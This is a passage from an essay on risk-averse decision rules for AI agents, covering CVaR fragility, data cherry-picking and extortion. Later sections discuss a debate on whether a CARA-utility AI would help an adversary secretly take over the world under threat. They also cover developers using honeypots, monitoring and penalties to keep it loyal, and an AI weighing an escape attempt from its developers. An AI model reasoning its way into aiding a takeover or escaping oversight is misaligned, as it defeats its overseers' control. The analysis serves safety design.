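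The agent also can't detect the error from its own estimate of risk. As the sample shrinks towards the size below which the optimisation has no solution, the CVaR that the agent calculates for its chosen portfolio falls to zero, while the true CVaR grows without limit.

Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, saw the same pattern in simulations modelled on five US stock indices. They gave an investor 50 months of data, about as much as financial firms like to use, and repeated the experiment 50 times. In a market with occasional heavy losses, the investor estimated that its portfolios had CVaRs between about 11% and 50% of the money invested, but the true CVaRs were between about 27% and 106%. Randomly chosen portfolios also looked a little safer than they were, but optimising made the bias larger because it favours portfolios whose risks the sample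 happens to understate.

In a normal market, an investor who wanted a low CVaR often did better by minimising variance than by minimising estimated CVaR. When the target return was 0.4% a month, the true CVaR of the minimum-variance portfolios ranged from 6.1% to 6.9%, compared with 6.2% to 9.4% for the portfolios that minimised estimated CVaR. This advantage isn't universal, since minimising CVaR improved faster as the sample grew in the market with the heaviest tails.

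Limits on borrowing stop the bet from growing indefinitely, but Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that they only hide the instability. An agent that can't sell short puts everything into whichever asset happened to do best in the sample, and may switch to a different one when the next sample arrives. They think this is in a way worse, because a portfolio at its limits looks like an ordinary result, while an infinite answer is an obvious error. *The instability of downside risk measures* (Varga-Haszonits and Kondor, 2008) found that fitting a smooth distribution, in this case a normal curve, to the data made CVaR and VaR less unstable, although sometimes there was still no solution.

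Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, suggests that investors should perhaps worry about large gains as well as losses, because a gain that looks free of risk may be an accident of the sample. Downside measures ignore large gains on the theory that nobody needs protection from them. If a whole industry uses the same measure on the same data, everyone makes the same mistake at once. The same would apply to many copies of one AI.

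### A bet that looks safe at any size

A CVaR agent may accept unlimited risk even when it knows the odds exactly, so more data doesn't always solve the problem. Consider a bet that wins $10 with 99.9% probability and loses $100 with 0.1%. Its CVaR at 5% is (0.001 × −100 + 0.049 × 10) / 0.05 = $7.80, so the agent accepts. At 10,000 times the stakes, the CVaR is $78,000, so the agent prefers the larger bet even though it has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 million.

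A risk-averse rule can choose the riskier action when its risk measure is positively homogeneous, meaning that doubling a bet doubles its measured risk. An agent that likes a bet at one size then prefers the same bet at any larger size. Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, study investors who weigh expected return against a measure with this property. They show that these investors may have no efficient portfolio, because they can always find another with more expected return and no more risk. They also prove that only a measure as conservative as the worst case rules this out in general.

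A maximin agent refuses the bet at every size because it could lose money. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 accepts the $10 version but refuses the $100 version. A designer who wants an AI to avoid very large gambles therefore has a strong reason to prefer CARA to CVaR, or to separately limit the size of any bet.

### When the records stop at $50

Even a large amount of data may not show an agent how bad the worst outcomes are. A sensor may have a maximum reading, or a simulator may end each run at a crash and never count the damage. Engineers also sometimes train reinforcement learners on clipped rewards, so that any loss beyond a limit counts as the limit.

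Suppose an agent must choose between a sure loss of $40 and a gamble that loses $10,000 with 4% probability and otherwise gains $10. The worst 5% of the gamble's outcomes consists of the 4% chance of losing $10,000 and 1 percentage point of the chance of gaining $10, so its CVaR at 5% is (0.04 × −10,000 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = −$7,998. The agent should take the sure loss.

If the records show every loss above $50 as a loss of $50, the same calculation gives (0.04 × −50 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.05 = −$38. The gamble now looks slightly better than the sure loss, so the agent follows the rule correctly and accepts a 4% chance of losing $10,000.

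The other rules show that risk aversion didn't cause this mistake. The last column gives the highest cut-off that makes each agent choose the gamble.

| Rule | Sure loss | Gamble, as recorded | Gamble, in truth | Chooses the gamble if records stop below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | −40 | 7.60 | −390.40 | $1,240 |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | −40 | about 6.80 | about −9,678 | about $275 |
| CVaR at 5% | −40 | −38 | −7,998 | $52.50 |
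| Maximin | −40 | −50 | −10,000 | $40 |
| VaR at 5% | −40 | 10 | 10 | any level |

The risk-neutral agent makes the same mistake, and would even if the records went down to $1,200. An adversary has to hide much more of the tail to mislead the CVaR agent, and more still to mislead the maximin agent. The adversary doesn't need to mislead the VaR agent, but that agent's valuation would drop from $10 to −$10,000 if the chance of disaster rose just above 5%. Mulumudi and colleagues show that the cut-off between tail and ordinary outcomes can jump like this after an arbitrarily small change in the data when very few outcomes lie near it.

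Capping losses can be reasonable if the cap is high enough. Mulumudi and colleagues let the cap rise with the sample size n. If the variance is finite, they set the cap at √(Mn), where M is an upper limit on the average squared loss. For the gamble above, M is about 4 million, so with 100 records the cap is $20,000 and doesn't reduce any of the losses. But the designer has to know M in advance. An agent that estimated M from the 100 records with no loss above $50 would get 196 and set the cap at $140. If a $10,000 loss occurred later, the agent would count only $140 of it.

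### Caution about the wrong uncertainty

A maxmin agent can still choose badly when its information is complete and accurate. Nate Soares's essay *Knightian uncertainty* describes a "Game of Drawers" in which a player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and has to choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 1% chance of winning $99,300, otherwise lose $1,000 (average $3) | $2 |
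| Box 2 | 1% chance of winning $99,500, otherwise lose $1,000 (average $5) | $10 |

Most people would choose drawer B and take the certain gain. An agent that uses maxmin expected utility, with utility equal to money, compares the lowest average payoff each drawer could have. That is $3 for A and $2 for B, so the agent picks A and loses $1,000 in 99% of games. A risk-neutral agent that thought the boxes were equally likely would value A at $4 and B at $6, so it would choose B. It would pick A only if it thought Box 1 was more than 83% likely.

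Soares concludes that the rule divides uncertainty into two kinds, making the agent too defensive about one and as reckless as anybody about the other. The agent assumes the worst about which box it faces, where little is at stake, but ignores the spread of outcomes inside drawer A, where it could lose $1,000. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has the same weakness.

The best reply is that Soares leaves out the rule's utility function. Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula contains one alongside a set of probability distributions, and a designer doesn't have to make utility equal to money. The averages in Box 1 differ by only a dollar, so very slight risk aversion reverses the choice. With CARA utility, the maxmin agent takes drawer B once the risk-aversion coefficient a exceeds about 0.00000002 per dollar. The game is therefore a weak argument against maxmin in general, though it is a good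 one against maxmin with money as utility.

Soares accepts that caution belongs in the utilities, and infers that the maxmin part is unnecessary, because an agent with the right utilities can maximise their expected value and play defensively whenever it has evidence of an adversary. But a concave utility function doesn't protect an agent whose probabilities are wrong. Suppose an agent with a = 0.000001 believes that the top prize in Box 1's drawer A has a 10% chance. It values the drawer at about $8,600 and takes the gamble. If it instead allows for any chance between 1% and 10%, and assumes the worst, it values the drawer at about −$45 and refuses. A designer therefore needs a set of distributions to guard against bad estimates, as well as a concave utility function to guard against bad luck.

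Soares's essay ends with a dialogue in which the maxmin agent defends itself further by saying that it cares only about the least favourable world, and that anyone who maximises an average also leaves some version of themselves worse off. The preference is consistent, but it is little help to an owner who wanted the agent to avoid large losses.

A dealer could make money from this mistake. If the dealer owns Box 2 and the player knows it, the player chooses drawer B, which costs the dealer $10. If the dealer lets the player believe the box might be Box 1, the maxmin player chooses drawer A, which costs the dealer $5 on average. The dealer does this without lying about the gamble, by leaving the value of the safe option unclear.

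### How people satisfy a risk limit and keep the risk

Financial firms have used VaR limits since the 1990s, so their experience is some evidence of what happens when a tail measure becomes a target. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how an investor would behave under such a limit. Their investor maximises expected utility, can trade continuously, and must keep the probability of ending below a chosen wealth level at or under α.

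Suppose an investor starts with $100 and must keep the chance of ending below $90 to 1%. The cheapest way to comply is to insure against moderately bad outcomes but not the very worst ones, because protection against a crash costs the most. The investor pays for this insurance by accepting less wealth in the other outcomes, including a crash.

| | Ordinary year (94%) | Slump (5%) | Crash (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
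| Final wealth without the limit | $110 | $80 | $60 |
| Final wealth with the limit | $109 | $90 | $55 |

The limit cuts the chance of ending below $90 from 6% to 1%, but the investor loses $45 in a crash instead of $40. Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern holds generally in their model when the limit is tight enough to affect the investor's choices. The investor is risk-averse throughout, so the larger loss comes from the way the limit measures risk.

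They suggest limiting the expected size of losses instead. With reasonable parameters, expected losses can be several times larger under the VaR limit than under this alternative. They also find that VaR limits make the market more volatile when prices fall and less volatile when prices rise. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, who built on this model, found that such limits usually reduce volatility but sometimes make extreme losses more likely.

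These results are theoretical and depend on the model's assumptions. When Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden jumps in prices, the investor moved towards insuring against everything, which eased the problem. Results on CVaR limits are mixed. In one calculation in *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (2026), a binding limit lowered the investor's average exposure to risky assets from 40% to about 25%, as a regulator would hope, and reduced expected final wealth by about 1.1%.

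By contrast, *A Martingale approach to continuous Portfolio Optimization under CVaR like constraints* (2025) describes a lottery-like plan in which the investor finishes with the highest permitted wealth about 5.5% of the time, with nothing 0.08% of the time, and otherwise exactly at the threshold. This investor maximises expected wealth, so only the tail limit restrains its risk-taking. Adding a tail limit to a risk-neutral agent may therefore produce much stranger behaviour than adding one to an agent that is already risk-averse.

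People can also change how risk is measured. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, built up a large portfolio of credit derivatives in London. In January 2012, the office's VaR rose enough to push the whole bank over its limit. At the end of that month, the office adopted a new VaR model, and its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million for the same positions. In 2013, a US Senate subcommittee found that the portfolio had roughly tripled in the first quarter of 2012 and that the bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

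The bank's inquiry found errors in the spreadsheets behind the new model. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers where the modeller had intended their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. Even if the error was accidental, the people who used the model had little reason to look for it, because it made a larger position easier to take.

Three statistical studies suggest that the problem goes beyond one bank. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compared banks' reported VaR with their later trading losses. A bank that reports the loss it expects to exceed on 1% of days should exceed it two or three times a year. When a bank's equity fell, holding capital against risk became more costly, and the bank's losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often in the next quarter.

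In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), Plosser and Santos compared the risk estimates of banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower. These banks all face the same risk of default, so differences between borrowers can't explain differences in their estimates. Banks with less capital reported lower risks, and the gap could reach one percentage point over a whole loan portfolio.

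In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied a German reform that let banks set capital requirements with their own models. For loans assessed with these models, banks reported default probabilities 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. This is the strongest sign of intent in the three studies, since an honest error in the model would have lowered the interest rates as well.

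The last two studies concern loans rather than trading, and none of the three involves an automated agent. They are still relevant to AI because a regulator relying on a bank's risk estimates is in much the same position as a cautious agent relying on someone else's data. In both cases, the party supplying the numbers gains when the risk looks small.

### Choosing what the agent sees

An adversary who wants a cautious agent to take a risk has to hide the danger, rather than plant false losses in the agent's log. It can often do this using only genuine records.

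**The adversary can choose which period the agent sees.** Suppose assets A and B are equally good and the adversary wants to sell A. In ten years of monthly records, there is about an 87% chance that A beat B at least five months in a row. The adversary shows the agent only those months. An agent that minimises its worst loss, its CVaR or any other coherent risk measure will then buy as much A as its limits allow, and sell B short to fund the purchase.

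An adversary can make a worst-loss agent take more risk by deleting a single record. If A beat B in 59 months out of 60, only the one exception keeps the agent from making an unlimited bet on A, so removing that month has more effect than any other change to the data. The agent is this sensitive because it focuses on extreme outcomes, which is also why a single false loss can make it more cautious.

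**It can offer more choices.** By the coin-tossing formula, a worst-loss agent with 60 months of data has a better than 99% chance of finding a best portfolio with 20 assets, but only about a 1% chance with 40. A dealer who keeps adding genuine products can therefore make it almost certain that some combination of them never lost money in the sample. The agent finds that combination itself, so the dealer doesn't have to recommend it.

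**The adversary can choose which log to show.** The gamble with a 4% chance of losing $10,000 has about a 13% chance of producing no such loss in 50 trials. If the adversary runs ten series of 50 trials and gives the agent the best one, the chance that its log shows no loss rises to about 75%. With such a log, the agent sees only 50 gains of $10, so every rule in the table chooses the gamble over a sure loss of $40.

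An auditor who checked each record in these cases would find nothing false, because the adversary deceives by selecting which records to show. To detect this, the auditor would need to know how many periods, products or logs the adversary could choose from.

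## Do risk-averse agents give in to threats?

An adversary can threaten an agent without deceiving it. It openly says it will cause a disaster unless the agent obeys, and it may easily be able to do so. The economist Daniel Ellsberg analysed threats as a game in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959. In this game, the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can accept the outcome or punish the victim. Punishing the victim usually harms the threatener too, so carrying out the threat may be irrational once the victim has refused. The victim therefore has reason to doubt the threat.

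Ellsberg listed four ways to overcome this doubt. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, or stake something it will lose if it backs down. It can make the victim unsure what would be rational, or it can appear irrational or, like Hitler, actually be irrational. Slate (2013), in an article about the lecture, describes a woman who walked into a bank in December 1958 and put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter. In a note, she told the teller that it was acid and that she would throw it unless she got what she wanted. The teller didn't have to be convinced of either claim, because even a small chance of being burned was a good reason to hand over somebody else's money.

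### How believable a threat has to be

Suppose that complying costs the agent c = $10, that punishment costs it D = $1,000, and that the threatener will leave the agent alone if it complies. A risk-neutral agent complies if its credence that refusing will lead to punishment is above c/D, or 1%. An agent using CVaR at α = 5% complies if that credence is above αc/D, or 0.05%. These critical credences are the same as for a friendly warning that inaction may lead to a disaster, because neither rule distinguishes a disaster that somebody causes on purpose from an accident.

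A threatener who faces a CVaR agent may therefore not need any of Ellsberg's techniques. The agent gives in even if it is 99.9% sure that the threatener won't carry out such an irrational threat, while a risk-neutral agent with the same beliefs refuses.

But a threatener may also punish an agent that complies. A blackmailer can take the money and publish the documents anyway. Let r be the probability of punishment after a refusal and s the probability after compliance. A risk-neutral agent complies when r − s exceeds c/D, and a CVaR agent when it exceeds αc/D, provided that both probabilities are below α. A CARA agent complies when

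1 + r(e^(aD) − 1) > e^(ac) × [1 + s(e^(aD) − 1)].

The table gives the lowest r at which each agent gives in.

| Rule | Threatener never punishes compliance | Punishes it 1% of the time | Punishes it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.05% | 1.05% | never gives in |
| VaR at 5% | 5% | 5% | never gives in |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | 0.0005% | 1.11% | 11.05% |
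| Maximin | any | never gives in | never gives in |

The CARA agent is much harder to threaten if it slightly doubts that paying will prevent the punishment. If s, the chance of being punished after paying, is zero, the agent gives in when refusing adds about 0.0005 percentage points to the risk. If s is 1%, refusing has to add 0.106 points, over 200 times as much. At 10%, the CARA agent is slightly harder to threaten than the risk-neutral one. This is because paying $10 leaves the agent $10 poorer if the punishment happens anyway, when it can least afford the loss. Under CARA, the payment multiplies the disutility of every outcome by e^(0.1), or about 1.105, so r, the chance of being punished after refusing, has to be at least 10.5% larger than s before paying is worthwhile.

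A maximin agent gives in only if compliance removes the worst case. If the threatener might strike even after being paid, the agent could lose $1,010 by paying and at most $1,000 by refusing, so it refuses. If the punishment would destroy everything the agent owns, the worst case is the same whether or not it pays, so the agent is indifferent. The designer then has to add a tie-breaking rule. Comparing the next-worst outcomes would favour refusal, because an agent that refuses and goes unpunished keeps the $10.

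This helps defenders of maximin, because an agent that takes every possibility seriously should also consider that an extortionist may break its word. An adversary can avoid this problem by making betrayal impossible, for instance by handing over the only copy of the documents in exchange for the money.

An agent using maxmin expected utility compares the highest r it considers possible with the highest s. If it knows nothing about the threatener, the two may be equal, in which case it refuses. The threatener can lower the highest s the agent considers possible by building a record of always sparing those who pay. The threatener gains nothing from making clear what happens to those who refuse, because the agent already assumes the worst.

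### A threat to destroy everything the AI has

In 2026, Forethought's proposal to train AIs with CARA utility led to an online debate about threats. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography and decision theory, asked what such an AI would do if it received a message that seemed to come from a foreign adversary. The sender demands that the AI help it secretly take over the world. It threatens to strike the AI's data centres and leave the AI with nothing if it judges that the AI isn't trying its hardest, and promises to protect the AI and keep it well supplied with resources for ever if the takeover succeeds. Wei Dai thought the AI would give in, since that seemed the best way to avoid catastrophe.

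Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that the developers can make the same threat more credibly. This version of the AI values resources for their own sake and can't have less than $0. A salary worth $800 already gives it 99.97% of the utility it could ever have, so it mainly wants to avoid ending up with nothing. The developers can take away its salary if they catch it working for someone else. They can watch it closely, they have committed to punishing misbehaviour, and they have a record of keeping such commitments. The adversary can't monitor the AI as well, so it may strike an AI that obeyed or spare one that didn't. Striking the AI is also more extreme than stopping its salary, and more likely to fail.

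Thornley also argues that the message might be a honeypot, a test in which the developers pose as an adversary. If the AI assigns probability h to this, it loses everything with probability at least h by giving in and at most 1 − h by refusing (assuming that the developers never punish a loyal AI by mistake). When h is above 50%, refusing is safer even if a real adversary would certainly strike. If a real adversary would strike only 10% of the time, refusing is safer when h is above about 9%.

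Developers can send thousands of fake threats, while real ones should be rare, so they could easily push h above 50%. However, this works only if the AI can't tell fake threats from real ones, and a determined adversary can help it tell them apart. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats could lead to large-scale suffering, points out that a threatener can show commitment by carrying out part of the threat. An adversary that destroyed one data centre would show that it was willing to strike. It would also show that its message was real, because developers are unlikely to bomb their own equipment. The AI would then have to compare its chance of being caught with its chance of being bombed. If it put these at 5% and 50%, it would probably give in.

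### The two-ratio test

Wei Dai's second example has no floor. It uses the AI from the earlier example, which values blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. The adversary now threatens to make red paperclips, launch them into space and then destroy the Earth, perhaps by starting a nuclear war, so that nobody can ever make blue ones again.

Thornley's answer relies on the AI's strong interest in making catastrophes less severe. If a dollar buys one blue paperclip, an AI with a = 0.01 that can spend $394 regards any catastrophe as only about a fiftieth as bad (e^(−3.94)), however many red paperclips it involves. We can therefore treat the AI as trying to minimise the chance of an unmitigated catastrophe. Thornley's test for whether it gives in follows in three steps:

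1. The AI gives in if an unmitigated catastrophe is less likely when it gives in than when it refuses.
2. An unmitigated catastrophe happens only if the adversary executes the threat and the mitigation fails. The AI therefore gives in if P(execution | gives in) × P(failure | gives in) is less than P(execution | refuses) × P(failure | refuses). Here "failure" means that the mitigation fails once the adversary has executed the threat.
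3. Dividing both sides gives the condition P(failure | gives in) / P(failure | refuses) < P(execution | refuses) / P(execution | gives in).

Thornley calls the left side the developers' ratio and the right side the adversary's ratio. The AI gives in when the adversary's ratio is larger.

Suppose the adversary would execute the threat with probability 2% if the AI refused and 1% if it gave in, so the adversary's ratio is 2. The mitigation would fail with probability 10% if the AI refused and 50% if it gave in, because the developers might catch the AI giving in and stop paying. The developers' ratio is 5, which is higher than the adversary's, so the AI refuses. It then faces a 2% × 10% = 0.2% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe, compared with 1% × 50% = 0.5% if it gave in.

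The adversary's ratio depends on how well it can tell what the AI did. How often it follows through cancels out. Suppose it correctly recognises disobedience 80% of the time, wrongly sees disobedience in an obedient AI 40% of the time, and follows through 2.5% of the time when it thinks the AI disobeyed. It then follows through against 2% of disobedient AIs and 1% of obedient ones, as in the example. If it always followed through when it thought the AI disobeyed, the figures would be 80% and 40%, and the ratio would still be 2. An adversary that rarely follows through is therefore as effective as one that always does, but a poorly informed adversary is much less effective.

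Thornley thinks the developers very likely win this contest because they can watch the AI more closely and are more credible. But they need far more credibility to win it than to prevent a rebellion. In Forethought's main example, the AI gives the developers only a 51% chance of paying what they promised. If it also gives them a 51% chance of paying for mitigation, then by its estimate the mitigation fails at least 49% of the time even when the AI is loyal. The developers' ratio then can't exceed 1/0.49, or about 2, and a moderately well-informed adversary could beat that. If the AI gave the developers a 98% chance of paying, the limit would be 50.

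The size of the payment also matters. The test counts a mitigated catastrophe as harmless, but after $394 of mitigation it is still about 2% as bad as an unmitigated one. Including this remaining harm lowers the developers' ratio in the example from 5 to about 4.3, and no amount of reliability could raise it above 51. Paying $1,000 would raise that limit to about 22,000, which is another reason for developers to pay more than the minimum.

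### When the AI can't soften the disaster

Wei Dai objected that the developers' ratio in the paperclip example is about 1. No payment can make up for a million red paperclips followed by a nuclear war, so the mitigation fails whatever the AI does. With the same adversary as before, the AI faces a 2% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe if it refuses and a 1% chance if it gives in, so it gives in. It would also give in if the probabilities were 0.0002% and 0.0001%, so even a barely credible threat works as long as giving in makes the catastrophe less likely.

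Thornley granted the premise but replied that developers could promise extra pay to any AI that brings them credible evidence of a threat. This works only if the AI receives and spends the reward before the adversary strikes. Money the AI spent before the threat arrived doesn't affect its decision, because the AI keeps the benefit whether it gives in or refuses.

In another exchange under the same proposal, Thornley calls this "banking" a payment, which means using it in a way that a later catastrophe can't undo. For example, an AI that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could launch some into space. If the AI in Wei Dai's case were certain that it could bank the reward in time, about $70 would be enough to overcome an adversary's ratio of 2, but no reward would be enough if it thought the chance was 50% or less.

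The reply is therefore fairly convincing when the adversary is slow and the AI's goals are easy to bank. Thornley thinks that almost all goals can be banked at least partly. But an AI that cared only about humanity's long-term survival would find it hard to bank any of that in advance. The adversary could also give the AI a deadline of an hour.

An adversary also has to know what the AI values before it can threaten those things, and Thornley suggests that developers might be able to keep this secret. That might work for an AI with strange goals that only its developers have discovered. It won't work for an AI that cares about human welfare, as its published specification says it should, because everyone already knows what to threaten. (Some researchers would instead give the AI a surrogate goal, something harmless for extortionists to target.)

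### Developers who make threats of their own

Wei Dai also argued that the developers could protect the AI in the paperclip case only by making the same threat as the adversary, which no developer would find ethically acceptable. Thornley replied that a much smaller threat might be enough. Suppose the developers threaten to make a few red paperclips if they catch the AI working for an adversary. The worst outcome is now that both sides carry out their threats, and the AI can best avoid it by staying loyal to whichever side sees more of what it does.

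Under the CARA formula, the developers' threat can be much smaller than the adversary's. Suppose the developers catch a disloyal AI half the time and wrongly accuse a loyal one 0.1% of the time, and the adversary again executes its threat with probability 2% if the AI refuses and 1% if it complies. The developers then need to threaten only about 110 red paperclips to make the AI refuse, even though the adversary is threatening a million. Each extra red paperclip makes any catastrophe about 1% worse for this AI, so a small penalty still matters on top of an enormous disaster.

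Thornley's other suggestion is to test the AI constantly with fake threats (honeypots) and promise that each time it gives in to one, there is a tiny probability that the developers will make red paperclips. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 threats are tests, and giving in to a real one lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The developers then have to carry out their own threat after roughly one in 100,000 failed tests. But this time their threat has to be about as terrible as the adversary's. The developers' penalty and the adversary's disaster never happen together, so a small penalty can't multiply the badness of the disaster, and 110 red paperclips alone hardly matter to an AI that fears a million. An adversary could always threaten a larger disaster, and the developers would have to match it.

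Thornley is unsure whether developers would accept either plan, but considers both less bad than copying the adversary's threat and thinks they may be unnecessary. The first plan looks tolerable if the AI hates paperclips, but if it hates human suffering, the developers would have to promise to cause some.

Wei Dai objected more broadly to relying on the power to punish. Once an AI has saved a substantial amount, another day's pay adds almost nothing to its utility, so it obeys mainly because the developers could take away what it has and because they protect it from others. But the developers might also ruin the AI through human error, institutional decay or a change in politics. The AI might prefer to take the risk of escaping once and then protect itself. Wei Dai compared the arrangement to seizing something a scientist treasures and threatening to destroy it unless the scientist works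 for nominal pay.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the developers ruin the AI, and a 10% chance that an escape attempt fails. After about ten and a half years, the accumulated risk of staying exceeds the risk of trying to escape. Thornley replied that a CARA AI doesn't look that far ahead in practice. However much it already has, it badly wants the next $400 and cares very little about anything beyond that. At $10 a day, it earns $400 in 40 days, and the chance that the developers ruin it in that time is about 0.1%. An escape attempt would put the same money at much greater risk.

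This reply also depends on whether the AI has already spent its earlier wages on things nobody can take away. If it has, only the next few weeks' pay is at stake. If its savings sit in an account that the developers could empty, it has far more than $400 to protect, and Wei Dai's calculation applies again. Spending its wages promptly would also make it harder for outsiders to threaten the AI with the loss of its money.

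### Why bribes fail where threats succeed

The same utility function that makes this AI sensitive to threats makes it very hard to bribe. It prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Thornley notes that once offers reach about $500, the AI compares them only by how credible they are.

To compare bribes and threats, suppose an AI is certain to receive $500 from its developers unless it helps an adversary. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the adversary will carry out its offer to pay for help or its threat to punish a refusal.

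| Agent | Bribe needed | Threatened loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | over $50,000 | over $50,000 |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | no bribe is enough | about $960 |

Bribes and threats work equally well on the risk-neutral AI. The CARA AI refuses any bribe, because a 1% chance of unlimited wealth has a utility of 0.01 and the $500 has a utility of 0.993. But it gives up the $500 for certain when threatened with losing $960. The $960 figure assumes that the AI can fall into debt or suffer an equivalent harm. If it can lose only the $500, it doesn't give in to the threat either, because giving in would cost it the same $500 for certain.

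Wei Dai suggested that the AI might also stop resisting bribes if it expected to fight a war. Suppose a hostile alien species will fill the universe with red paperclips unless the AI wins, and the AI needs at least $1 million to win. A payment of $1,000 is then nearly worthless to it, while a 1% chance of $1 million is valuable, so it would behave like a risk-seeking agent, and a large bribe could easily sway it. Thornley agreed that this would follow if winning the war were the only way to reduce the risk of an unmitigated catastrophe, but he thought that condition was unlikely to hold. If the AI assigns even a fairly small probability to money being useful in some other way, it becomes risk-averse again.

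### When extortion pays

Unlike a briber, who pays when the target agrees, a threatener has to spend money only when the target refuses, so threatening an agent that nearly always gives in costs little on average. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and destroys all of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If she is committed to pressing it whenever Bob refuses, and he gives in with probability g, her expected profit in dollars is 1,000g − 500(1 − g), which is positive if g is above one third.

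But Alice doesn't have to commit to pressing the button every time Bob refuses. If Bob is risk-neutral and believes her, a 10% chance of losing $10,000 is enough to make him pay, so she can bind herself to a lottery that presses the button with that probability. This cuts her expected cost from a refusal from $500 to $50. If Bob uses CVaR at 5%, a 0.5% chance is enough, and a refusal costs her only $2.50 on average. The threat is then profitable on average even if Bob has only a 0.25% chance of giving in. Bob's caution makes him more likely to pay and makes the threat cheaper for Alice.

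The essay gives three rough conditions for extortion to work well:

- The threatener can gain much more than it can lose.
- What the target saves by refusing and going unpunished is small compared with what it loses if the threatener punishes it, with both measured against giving in.
- The threat hurts the target much more than it hurts the threatener.

Alice gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if she presses the button, which costs Bob 20 times as much, or $10,000. Compared with paying, Bob saves $1,000 if he refuses and Alice doesn't press the button, but loses another $9,000 if she does. The ratio of gain to loss is one to nine in dollars, but about one to 12,800 in utility if Bob has CARA utility with a = 0.001. Risk aversion therefore affects the second condition most directly, and a threatener can meet it by threatening much less harm.

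Suppose Bob can retaliate with a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat then costs her $2,500 instead of $500. If she always punishes refusals, she needs Bob to give in more than 71% of the time to profit on average. But if she uses the lottery that is just frightening enough to make the CVaR version of Bob give in, a refusal still costs her only about $11 on average. Bob's counterthreat also has to be credible, and Alice may doubt that someone so afraid of losses would choose to lose another $1,000.

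Carrying out a threat makes the threatener's next threat more believable, but it may also put off people who would otherwise have traded with it. According to the essay, the overall effect is probably bad for the threatener in most cases, but this is far from certain. For the target, the main effect is that giving in encourages others to make demands, which is one reason to adopt a general policy of refusing. If paying $1,000 led to two more demands of the same size, complying would cost $3,000 in total. A risk-neutral Bob would then refuse unless he thought the chance of punishment was above 30%.

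It isn't obvious who benefits when the two sides can predict each other. A threatener has no reason to make a threat if it can see that the target will refuse, but a target who can see that the threatener is committed has a reason to give in. An advanced AI might be able to predict people very well even if they can't predict it. One argument in the essay is that this would favour the people, because the AI could recognise their commitments but couldn't convince them of its own. A person could then commit to a threat, confident that the AI would notice.

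Threatening many targets at once is harder than threatening one. Suppose Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten copies of an AI, and she would press it unless all of them paid. Each copy would be tempted to let the others pay, and would know that it might pay and be punished anyway. A maximin copy that couldn't be sure the other nine would pay would have no reason to pay either. Having several extortionists may also help the target, because it can't satisfy all of them and so has more reason to refuse them all.

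Extortion is less attractive to a threatener who is also risk-averse, and the essay suggests that making agents more risk-averse could deter them from threatening others. If Alice had CARA utility with a = 0.01 and had to punish every refusal, she would make her original demand only if she thought Bob was more than 99.3% likely to pay, compared with 33% if she were risk-neutral.

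## Do others take advantage of an agent that predictably backs down?

Other people can gain from a cautious agent without threatening it as an extortionist does. They only need to refuse to give way. Game theorists study this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The two negotiators in the earlier example were playing the same game. Each got 3 if both gave way, and each lost 10 if neither did. If only one gave way, that negotiator got 1 and the other got 5.

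The best response to a driver who always swerves is to go straight. Even an opponent terrified of crashing would do this, because there is no chance of a crash.

The driver who always swerves could do better by being slightly unpredictable. As in the negotiation, the opponent will swerve if there is just over a 15% chance that this driver will go straight. Suppose the driver goes straight 16% of the time and the opponent, knowing this, swerves. The driver then averages 0.84 × 3 + 0.16 × 5 = 3.32, compared with 1 before. But if the opponent hasn't noticed the change and keeps going straight, the driver averages 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 10 = −0.76. The agent has to risk crashing until its opponents learn, and a maximin agent won't take that risk.

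In the game of chicken, swerving predictably hurts an agent more than fearing a crash does. The game has two equilibria in which one driver always swerves and the other never does, and a mixed equilibrium in which each driver goes straight just often enough to leave the other indifferent. If the agent feels a crash as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the opponent has to go straight only about 2% of the time to make the agent indifferent, instead of 15%. The agent's own rate stays at 15%, because it depends on the opponent's fear. So in the mixed equilibrium, the opponent swerves more often when the agent is more afraid. Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, found a similar effect in a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to concede. One player's greater risk aversion can leave the opponent worse off, and a player may even want to look more risk-averse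 than it is.

I wouldn't rely on this to protect a cautious AI. In a game of chicken, if everybody knows that one driver is much more afraid than the other, they will probably expect that driver to swerve, which leads to the equilibrium in which the more fearful driver always swerves.

### Splitting $100

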